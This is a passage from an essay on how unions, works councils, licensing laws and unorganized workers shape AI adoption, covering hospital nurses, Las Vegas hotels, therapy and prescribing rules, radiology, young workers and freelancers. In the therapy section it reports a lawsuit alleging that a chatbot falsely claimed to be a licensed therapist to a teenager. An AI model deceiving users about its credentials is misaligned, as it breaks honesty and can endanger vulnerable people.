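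The union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), filed a grievance because the hospital had not met with it first. Montefiore denies replacing nurses with AI. It told the Bronx Times (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*) that the tool is a "nonclinical program" for paperwork. Its executives also claim not to know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. Datavant describes itself as an AI platform on its website.

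In December the nurses filed a second grievance because they suspect managers of doing some of the work, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). The suspicion could weaken the first grievance even if it is correct, because AI did not eliminate the work that managers have taken over.

To win under the AI clause, the union must show that Datavant's product is AI and that it caused the layoffs, but the hospital and its vendor hold most of the evidence. If the union succeeds, the clause entitles it to a meeting. The parallel clause at NewYork-Presbyterian is even harder to use because it requires that AI "directly causes" the loss of staff. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026) argues that this clause gives nurses discussions but no job protection. Its publisher,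 the World Socialist Web Site, is hostile to the union's leaders, but this reading of the clause is correct. Other contract terms did more for the twelve laid-off workers, who could use their seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, though some chose to retire.

Montefiore's contract also bars the hospital from requiring nurses to follow AI that overrides their reasonable clinical decisions. This protects a bedside nurse who disagrees with an alert, but it did not help the utilization reviewers. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) records that they had asked Montefiore to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review".

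Some health unions have tried to get involved earlier. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), a case study, describes a 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions that is meant to give workers a voice in every phase of adoption. The negotiators had different ideas of when "inception" occurs. This matters because a union consulted after the hospital has signed with a vendor is in roughly Montefiore's position.

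### Las Vegas hotels

The Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, settled with MGM, Caesars and Wynn in November 2023, just before a strike deadline. The contracts cover about 35,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold on Vegas Casinos*, and aim to protect jobs such as check-in clerk and bartender.

The parties did not release the contract language at the time, so this description of the terms relies on the union's leader, Ted Pappageorge. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*, he lists six months' notice, a role in choosing prototypes and vendors, training for affected workers, and severance of $2,000 for each year worked, with six months of health and pension benefits. In Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*,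 he adds that the terms still apply if a system is harmless when introduced but eliminates jobs later, because "AI learns".

The hotels may therefore automate anything they like once the six months are over. Severance will not do much to deter them from buying a machine that works, either. Wages and benefits reach about $37 an hour by the end of the five-year contract, or $77,000 a year for a full-time worker. A bartender with ten years' service would get $20,000 in severance, which a hotel would recover in a little over three months. The continued benefits would add a few weeks or months to that.

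The union can accept this partly because its housekeepers and cooks are at less risk from automation than its check-in clerks. This fits Parker's theory that unions covering many occupations tend to accept machines. A clerk can also ask for another job in the same hotel. Culinary Union contracts give members priority for open positions and the right to return to their jobs for up to 36 months after a layoff.

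### Who has a contract at all

Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. That percentage is slightly higher than the share who are union members, because it includes nonmembers covered by a union contract. About 130 million workers had no union contract in which to put an AI clause.

Union coverage varies widely by occupation. About 36 percent of education, training and library workers have a union, compared with 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. Marty Manley, a former union organizer, writes for American Compass that the share is under 6 percent in the private sector as a whole. That is at most 8 million of about 135 million private-sector workers, so at least half of all workers with a union contract work for a government. The better-covered private industries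 include utilities and commercial construction, at about 18 percent each, and transportation, at 16 percent. Hospitality is below 2 percent, which makes the unionized hospitality workers in Las Vegas very unusual.

Not every union contract has an AI clause. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists across the country, counts 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. Harvard rejected a union's proposed AI language. The university's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a committee for discussing concerns and leaves Harvard free to use AI "in its sole discretion".

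### Do unions and works councils slow adoption?

Economists have long had reason to expect unions to affect investment in automation. A company cannot easily take back a machine once it is installed, so a union can demand a share of the gains. A company that foresees this demand will invest less. But workers who trust that they will keep their jobs may help make new equipment work, which raises the return on buying it.

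American evidence mostly favors the first argument. In a 1991 book, Barry Hirsch compared several hundred large manufacturers and estimated that the typical unionized company invested about 13 percent less in plant and equipment than a similar nonunion one. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared companies where a union narrowly won a workplace election with companies where it narrowly lost. Three years later, the unionized companies were producing 8.7 percent fewer patents, and the quality of those patents, measured by citations, was 12.5 percent lower. This design is stronger because the outcome of a close vote is partly luck, but patents measure invention, and a company can adopt AI without inventing anything.

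Many European countries also have works councils, which employees elect to represent everyone in a workplace, union members or not. American law makes them hard to set up because it bars employers from funding worker organizations. A German works council can block software that monitors employees' behavior or performance until it and the employer agree on terms or an arbitration panel rules. Since 2021 it has also been able to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

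*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) uses a 2016 survey of German workplaces. Those with a works council had less digital technology than similar workplaces without one, except where many employees did physically heavy work. There, councils seemed to encourage the technology. *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) covers more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. Both studies compare workplaces at a single time, and well-run companies may be more likely to have both a council and robots, so neither study can show whether councils caused these differences.

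A change in German law gives better evidence, though it concerns seats on company boards. Companies of a certain type that incorporated before August 1994 had to keep giving workers a third of the seats, while small and medium-sized ones that incorporated later did not. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom* and found that companies with worker directors built up more capital and outsourced less, but did not pay higher wages.

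My reading of the European evidence would be too generous if it ignored how easily employers can sidestep a council's rights.

In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the company could not see the data and so was not monitoring anyone. French works councils have a right to be consulted, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it was already piloting until the consultation was over. The council gained a delay of some months and a chance to change the terms, about what notice clauses give American unions.

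### Newcomers and nonunion firms

The most serious criticism of these clauses is that they protect people who already have jobs and shift the losses to people who don't. Evidence from German industry suggests that this can happen on a large scale. *German Robots* (2017), by Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, estimates that each industrial robot installed between 1994 and 2014 eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 jobs in all, while growth in service jobs made up the loss. It found that robots did not raise existing factory workers' risk of losing their jobs, but that companies hired fewer young people. Unions and works councils are not solely responsible for this pattern, since German law makes dismissals expensive for all employers.

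American clauses are similar. Las Vegas severance rises with each year worked, and Montefiore's nurses could claim other jobs by seniority. The writers' contract protects the price of a script but not the number of scripts. The guild's summary of the 2026 deal refers to an "industry contraction" that has reduced the number of jobs, though the contraction has many causes besides AI.

Some clauses cover people who have not been hired yet. A rule that an editor must check every AI-written article applies to future editors too, and actors on their first job have the same right as stars to refuse a digital replica. Unions that want to protect newcomers would do better to bargain over how the work is done than over what happens to current workers.

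Manley argues that nonunion competition makes unionized companies reluctant to bargain over technology, since a union contract usually covers only one company. This is less of a problem in Hollywood, where the major studios bargain together, and on the Las Vegas Strip, where the big hotels all signed similar terms. Politico has no such protection, so a nonunion rival can publish unedited AI summaries of the next political convention, and readers may not mind.

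Employers can also move the work without losing any of it to a competitor, as the nurses accuse Montefiore of doing. Unions can legally resist this because the Supreme Court's reasoning in *National Woodwork* lets them bargain to preserve their members' work. A clause that treated a vendor's software as the hospital's own, and required the hospital to find out what the software was before signing, would have removed Montefiore's main defense.

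## Doctors, lawyers and other licensed workers

A union has to win an AI clause from an employer and then enforce it, but state law already protects doctors, lawyers and engineers, and employers cannot waive it. It is illegal for anyone without a licence to diagnose an illness, prescribe most drugs, sign off on a bridge or represent a client in court. Software can draft a diagnosis or a brief, but a licensed person has to issue the diagnosis or file the brief. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) cites government figures showing that about 20 percent of American workers hold a licence, twice the share who belong to a union.

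Licensing rules stop software from doing a job only where the law requires a person to do it. Every US state licenses commercial truck drivers, but Aurora could still run driverless trucks because the law did not clearly require a truck to have a driver.

### Why states license some jobs

Carollo and colleagues recorded when each of 48 states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. The share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to more than 20 percent. They tested several explanations for why states regulated the occupations they did.

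Risk to customers partly explains which jobs states regulate. Carollo and colleagues scored jobs on risk and complexity using written descriptions of their tasks. Jobs one standard deviation above average in the consequences of a mistake were 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state, and the same was true of jobs one standard deviation above average in complexity. The first occupations that states regulated, such as medicine and law, scored very high. By the middle of the twentieth century, states were licensing hairdressers and other workers whose jobs were no riskier than average.

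Between 1870 and 1940, trades that faced more competition from immigrants were also more likely to become regulated. States might have attracted immigrants and passed licensing laws for the same underlying reason, so Carollo and colleagues measured competition by the number of immigrants they predicted would enter each trade. They based the prediction on where earlier migrants from the same country had settled and what work those migrants did in other states.

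Professional associations had the clearest effect. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including doctors, lawyers, nurses and accountants. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by about 20 percentage points. It did not rise for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing. States later repealed less than 5 percent of all these laws, sometimes only after the trade had nearly vanished, as with horseshoers.

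If software now competes with licensed workers as immigrants once did, professional associations will probably ask legislatures for help. They cannot rely on licensing boards alone. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, was not immune from antitrust law when it told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because the state did not actively supervise the board.

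### Therapy

States have regulated AI in therapy faster than in any other licensed work. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first laws in 2025, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026). Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them.

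California's attempt, Senate Bill 903, shows most clearly who wanted these rules. Its sponsors were the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, a group representing behavioral health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. The telehealth company Teladoc, the hospitals' association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, took the same position.

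According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the bill would let therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and to record sessions if the patient agreed. AI could not diagnose patients, write treatment plans or assess how urgently someone needed care without a licensed professional's approval. Companies could not advertise a companion chatbot as a therapist.

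The doctors and hospitals argued that unlicensed therapy was already illegal, whoever or whatever provided it, and that the bill would restrict tools that direct patients to the right care. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses family therapists and counselors, said it would support the bill if the legislature amended it, while the Medical Board of California (2026), which licenses doctors, stayed neutral.

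The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). He had also vetoed the unions' bills on driverless trucks and port automation despite near-unanimous votes.

The safety case for such laws is serious. In a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, his mother alleges that a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. But many people cannot get a human therapist. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents with mental health problems had used a chatbot for support, and most of those found it helpful. It also reports preliminary studies in which purpose-built therapy chatbots had roughly half the effect of conventional cognitive behavioral therapy, which would still be a substantial benefit to someone who would otherwise get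 no treatment.

The bill would have done little for most of these users anyway. It exempted self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that avoids the word "therapist" could probably have kept comforting people. It would mainly have affected clinics, insurers and companies that sell therapy under that name, which are the ones likely to replace therapists with AI.

### Prescribing

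In the United States, patients can buy most drugs only with a prescription from a licensed practitioner. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act, a bill that would let AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the system.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that agrees to conditions. In January 2026 it announced a pilot that lets software from Doctronic, a health startup, renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes drugs for pain and for attention deficit disorder, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the software. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief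 executive, warned that leaving physicians out posed serious risks.

Renewals are the easiest part of prescribing to automate, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. Many doctors would also be glad to lose this work, as it often brings in little or no money. Utah's pilot is therefore a weak test of how hard doctors would fight software that started patients on new drugs.

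The pilot also shows how a profession can lose its protection while its licensing law remains in force. Carollo and colleagues found that states almost never repeal licensing laws. However, a state can exempt a company from such a law by granting it a waiver.

### Legal advice

Every state restricts the practice of law to lawyers, though states define it differently and courts do much of the enforcing. Nonlawyers can usually give general legal information, but they often can't legally apply the law to one person's problem, which is what a chatbot does when someone describes an eviction notice and asks what to do.

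Lawyers have used these rules against software before. In the 1990s a committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court sued the publisher of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. A federal judge barred its sale in Texas in early 1999. Within months the legislature exempted software that clearly states it does not replace a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban. Customers could already buy the product, and few voters were going to defend lawyers' fees for simple wills.

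The startup DoNotPay planned in 2023 to have AI whisper arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials, who objected to AI practicing law without a license, had threatened him with prosecution. In early 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer. The commission's objection does more for customers than the bar officials' did, because a company can resolve it by offering a product that works.

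Efforts to loosen licensing rules have had mixed results. Upsolve, a nonprofit, sued New York so that trained volunteers without law licences could advise people facing debt collection suits. A judge sided with it in 2022, but a federal appeals court set that decision aside in September 2025 and told the lower court to apply a less demanding test to the state's rule. A court that lets New York stop these volunteers would probably let it stop a chatbot too.

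The insurer Nippon Life also invoked licensing rules when it sued OpenAI in March 2026. It alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman challenge a settlement she had already signed. Companies that are often sued have their own interest in legal advice staying expensive.

England has taken a middle position between keeping AI out of legal work and letting it operate without lawyers. In May 2025, its solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The software does the routine work, the client approves each step, and named solicitors are responsible for the results.

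### Why a profession supports AI and then fights it

In 2020 two radiologists' organizations told the FDA that they supported software that helps radiologists but opposed software that reads scans without a physician confirming the result, even for scans that show nothing wrong. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) explains how a profession's income could produce that pattern.

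Suppose an insurer pays a medical practice for each scan that a doctor reviews. The practice earns a margin θ (theta) on each review, which is the fee minus the value of the doctor's time. AI of capability q saves the practice B(q) per case by doing parts of the work, such as measurements. It also eliminates x(q) paid reviews per case by doing the whole job. The practice's gain is

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

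Software can usually help with a report before it can replace one, so the savings come before the lost fees. The figures below use the paper's example, scaled so that θ is $50 and the savings can reach $25 per case.

| Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can do alone | Savings per case | Fees lost per case | Practice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| 50% | 16% | $12.50 | $7.93 | $4.57 |
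| 84% | 50% | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |

Doctors in this example would support AI in the first two rows and oppose it in the last two, even if their views about safety stayed the same.

The model then adds an official who decides how widely insurance covers AI and who listens to doctors as well as patients. If the official gives a dollar of benefit to patients twice the weight of a dollar lost by doctors, coverage stops expanding when one more case would benefit patients by half of what doctors would lose on it. This leaves out cases in which AI would benefit patients by up to about $2 in the third row and about $9 in the fourth. AI use may still be growing, but the gap between it and what would be best for patients, the adoption gap in the paper's title, widens as the software improves.

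An official who also sets the number of required human reviews can keep doctors' support another way, by requiring more reviews than patients would pay for. The excess is θ/(λc), where λ (lambda) is the weight on patients and c measures how quickly patients lose out as reviews depart from the ideal number. With θ at $50, λ at 2 and an invented c of $100, the official would require one extra review for every four cases. Because the excess doesn't depend on the software's capability, better software would not reduce it as long as the official could still add reviews.

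Fooken and colleagues give examples that fit their argument, but they did not collect or analyze any data. Computer-aided detection for mammograms spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate. Radiologists are still paid to read the mammograms when it is used. But Medicare also pays for a fully automated eye exam for people with diabetes. The paper suggests that such exams take little income from doctors if they mostly reach patients who would otherwise go unscreened.

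Other explanations also fit the radiologists' position. Software that works in one hospital may fail in another, and malpractice law tends to favor doctors who follow usual practice. If the model is right, doctors on salary should resist autonomous AI less than doctors paid per reading. Researchers could test this against the other explanations by comparing countries or hospital systems.

A theory based on fees alone does not easily explain California's therapy bill. Many members of the healthcare workers' union that sponsored it are salaried therapists at Kaiser Permanente, who lose no fee when a patient uses a chatbot instead. They could still lose their jobs, as Montefiore's nurses did, so a fuller model would include layoffs.

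### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with using AI to score each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
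|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group did not have more false alarms than the comparison group, and an interim analysis had found that it needed 44 percent fewer readings. When two radiologists check each woman's scan, 1,000 women require 2,000 readings, so the AI system would save about 880. If a reading takes a minute, that is nearly 15 hours of a radiologist's time.

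The benefit to patients is less certain than it looks from the first row. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number found between screenings should have fallen much further. Some were probably slow-growing tumors that later screening would have caught, and some might never have caused harm. The trial provides much better evidence that most women are not harmed by dropping the second reader.

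A rule requiring two human readers would still allow AI, and two radiologists using it might find even more cancers than the trial's mixed system did, though the trial did not test that combination. But the rule would eliminate nearly all the labor savings, so a clinic would have to buy the software for its accuracy alone. Human-operator rules similarly reduce the labor savings from driverless trucks. With two readers, patients would keep a second person who might notice when the software failed, for example on an unfamiliar machine, and radiologists would keep the work.

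A rule requiring one radiologist to read each image is easier to defend. A radiologist looked at every image in the trial, so its results do not show what would happen without one.

### Protecting the public or protecting incomes

Carollo and colleagues retell a possibly invented story from 1952 about tradesmen who asked a governor to license their trade. The governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or to create a monopoly, and their spokesman replied, "we're interested in a little of each." The researchers' data support the view that trades seek licensing for both reasons.

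Pasquale and Vaheesan, in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, defend licensing on two grounds. Patients and clients often cannot judge the quality of medical or legal work, even afterwards, so someone has to judge it for them. Pasquale and Vaheesan also see licences as a partial substitute for unions, since both raise wages by similar amounts. Carollo and colleagues offer weak support for that idea, finding that since 1980, states with fewer union members have been slightly more likely to regulate new occupations.

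R Street argues the opposite, that licences mostly protect people already in a trade and would make it harder for workers displaced by AI to enter one. It would rather have private certifiers vouch for quality. Research on medical supervision supports part of its case. Fooken and colleagues cite studies finding that prices fell when states relaxed restrictions on nurse practitioners, and that deaths did not rise when nurse anesthetists worked without a doctor's supervision.

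Private certification makes more sense for a simple will than for a new prescription, where a mistake can kill someone before the certifier's reputation suffers. For software, though, a professional's licence is an indirect test of quality, since regulators can test a program on thousands of cases, which they could never do with a doctor. The better reason to keep a licensed person involved is that someone must answer for mistakes, and insured companies could take on some of that responsibility, as Doctronic has in Utah.

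Licensed workers also use AI themselves. More than a quarter of psychiatrists in a survey cited by the Assembly committee use it for clinical notes. The American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 that they may use generative AI if they check its work and protect clients' secrets. Senator Steve Padilla's office summed up the professions' position well when it said of the California therapy bill that AI "can be a tool in the hands of licensed professionals" but cannot replace them.

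That position can be profitable. Lovén (2026) points out in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that the number of licence holders still sets the price of the work while AI drives down the cost of doing it. If a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract that used to take four hours and now takes one, the lawyer's earnings rise from $250 an hour to $1,000, until other lawyers with the same software cut their prices. Lovén thinks such gains are politically unstable, and suggests narrower licences for particular AI-assisted tasks or strict liability for whoever signs the result.

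Licensed workers who are employees may see little of that money. An employer that needs one signature per case can give each professional more cases and hire fewer of them, because licensing rules that require a qualified signature don't set how many professionals must share the work. Professionals may also face pressure to sign whatever the software produces. A second California bill, AB 2575, dealt with protection for clinicians who override the software. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as the therapy bill, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), so clinicians there kept their legal authority over the decision but gained no new protection for using it.

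## Office workers, freelancers and AI company staff without a union

Programmers, copywriters and customer support agents at American companies have the same legal right to form a union as nurses at a private hospital. Very few of them belong to a union, and their work rarely requires a licence, so an employer can have software do part of it without anyone's consent. Freelancers have even less protection, because they are independent contractors and a client can replace one by not offering the next job.

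### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked a fixed set of ADP's client companies, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how many of a job's tasks could be done in half the time or less with a language model.

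Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as it did in the other groups, up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent.

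In the first version of the study, from August 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. But the overall pattern hardly changes when the three economists leave out computer jobs.

Employers mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before, and base pay barely changed. The hiring shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, and it did not appear in those where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

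Call centers can use AI to cut jobs without layoffs. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, a study of freelancers in Bangladesh discussed below, cites an experiment in which an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. With that gain, a call center can answer the same number of calls with 13 percent fewer agents. Because turnover is high, it can make that reduction in a few months by not replacing people who leave.

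### Is the shortfall real, and did AI cause it?

Among other differences, exposed jobs employ more college graduates, and controlling for that halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think education may be part of how AI harms workers, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach from books. But the pandemic also disrupted recent graduates' education, which would hurt them in the same jobs. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 percentage points that young workers have lost since the mid-2020 peak only reversed that boom.

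In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to check the pattern, comparing young workers with older ones and exposed jobs with other jobs.

| Source | Data | Shortfall among young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP, two most exposed groups against the other three | 19% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP, most against least exposed group | 18 points, or 9 after allowing for education |
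| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points, against 13 in ADP over the same years |
| Meng and Chen | Government employment records, to the end of 2025 | 16% |
| Meng and Chen | Monthly household survey, to September 2026 | 12%, or 2% if each occupation in each state counts equally |

Meng and Chen's most serious objection is that in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, young workers in the same exposed industries also lost 15 and 18 percent relative to everyone else. Language models cannot have caused those losses. Employers may simply cut junior office hiring whenever they are nervous.

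Unlike the earlier declines, the recent one came without a recession. Outside the 2008–09 recession, the same comparison for 2004 to 2019 almost never showed a shortfall of more than 8 percent. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but this time their employment held steady or rose. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but by less than the 19 percent found in a sample of mostly larger companies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

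Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years, though there was no measurable effect on layoffs or job postings in exposed occupations. If the payroll evidence is right, the losses have fallen instead on people who were never hired. They get no notice or severance, and none of them can know that AI was the reason. Olson's theory of groups would predict almost no resistance from them, because they cannot identify one another.

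### Freelancers

AI's effect is easier to measure on online marketplaces, where every job has a posting, a price and a date. Most studies compare changes in work that AI can do with changes over the same months in work it cannot do. Demirci and colleagues used this design and found that posts for writing and coding jobs on a large platform fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived.

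*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compares freelancers in more and less affected occupations. The more affected freelancers had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings, according to the researchers' summary in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* These losses are much smaller than the fall in postings, perhaps because some freelancers moved to other kinds of work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators also completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while some technical freelancers gained.

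Demand for freelance writing has continued to decline. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that content-writing posts on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, fell more than twice as fast as posts overall over two years.

According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with the best track records lost the most. In the payroll evidence, by contrast, experience protected people. An experienced employee knows the company's customers and systems, but a freelancer usually sells only the finished piece, and AI helps cheaper competitors produce something similar.

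*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) measures how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates each predicted client demand on Upwork. The sample covers nearly 50,000 freelancers between 2021 and early 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review. After ChatGPT's release, price became a stronger predictor of client demand in job categories exposed to AI, while skills and experience became weaker predictors.

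Some companies have stopped hiring freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studies customers of Ramp, a business payments company. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, spending on freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent of these customers' total spending in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in late 2025, while spending on AI providers rose from zero to nearly 3 percent. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped. AI may not explain the whole decline, because the data begin a year before ChatGPT, when companies still relied heavily on remote contractors. Spending on AI also rose more than five times as much as spending on the marketplaces fell, so most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere.

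Freelancers also speed up the decline by using AI themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) calls the position of Bangladeshi freelancers an "adoption bind". Writers who use AI can take on more jobs at a lower price, and will take work from those who refuse. They all might do better under an agreed minimum price, which is roughly what Hollywood's writers won. But freelancers in dozens of countries have no union that could bargain for a minimum, and those who fixed prices together in the United States would risk breaking antitrust law.

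### Easy to automate, or easy to overrule?

AI probably came to writing, coding and translation first mainly because language models are good at them. Companies could train the models on huge amounts of existing text and code. A mistake in a draft usually takes someone a few minutes to fix, while a mistake by a driverless truck can kill people. A client can also test a chatbot in an afternoon.

Freelance work is even easier to automate, because the client has already written instructions, set a deadline and described the finished product. The same features also leave freelancers without power, since nobody depends on them once the file arrives. Comparing freelancers with dockworkers therefore cannot show whether ease of automation or lack of power matters more. A more useful comparison is between people whose work is similarly exposed to AI but who have different amounts of power.

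Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) draws on a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, ranging from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly 25 percent in the most exposed. Among employees in the same highly exposed occupation, those with a degree used AI more, as did those whose employers consulted them and let them influence decisions.

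Henseke's findings and the differences between countries both suggest that workers with a voice do not generally keep AI out. Adoption was highest in northern and western Europe, and the Nordic countries have some of the strongest unions in the world. The share of workers who regularly use computers explained most of the variation between countries, and workplace training explained some of the rest.

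The survey is a limited test of resistance because it asked whether people use AI themselves, and an employee who likes a writing assistant may still fight a system that replaces the whole department. It measured influence as an individual's say at work, which a senior employee can have without a union or works council. Most of the interviews also took place in early 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks alone.

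Meng and Chen provide a rough American test. The relative decline of young workers in exposed jobs was about 6 percentage points larger where union density was above the median, which one would not expect if unions were keeping AI out. This fits better with the evidence on robots in Germany, where companies protected existing workers and hired fewer new ones. But Meng and Chen added the comparison after seeing their main results, and they warn that it cannot show bargaining caused the difference. They found no difference between states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay them fees.

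Many office workers also do not want to resist automation. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. Workers favored automating 46 percent of the tasks, even after the survey prompted them to think about losing their jobs. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

Developers did not follow these preferences closely. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they were trying to automate, 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers did not particularly want to give up. Companies can therefore automate tasks against the wishes of workers without power, but some of the tasks they automate first are ones workers are glad to lose.

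Some of these workers resist informally. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 29 percent of employees admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, helped run the survey, and the survey defined sabotage very broadly. The definition would cover producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also using an unapproved AI tool, which is a sign of enthusiasm for AI. Refusing a tool may protect one worker for a while, but it gives no one contractual protection.

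Workers' weak resistance probably did not decide where office AI arrived first. It has had more effect on the terms on which it was adopted, because employers could hire fewer junior staff and clients could push prices down without negotiating with anyone.

### The people who build AI

Employees of AI companies usually have no union either, but they have been scarce enough to have power anyway. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because nearly all of the employees joined it, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and OpenAI was worth little without them.

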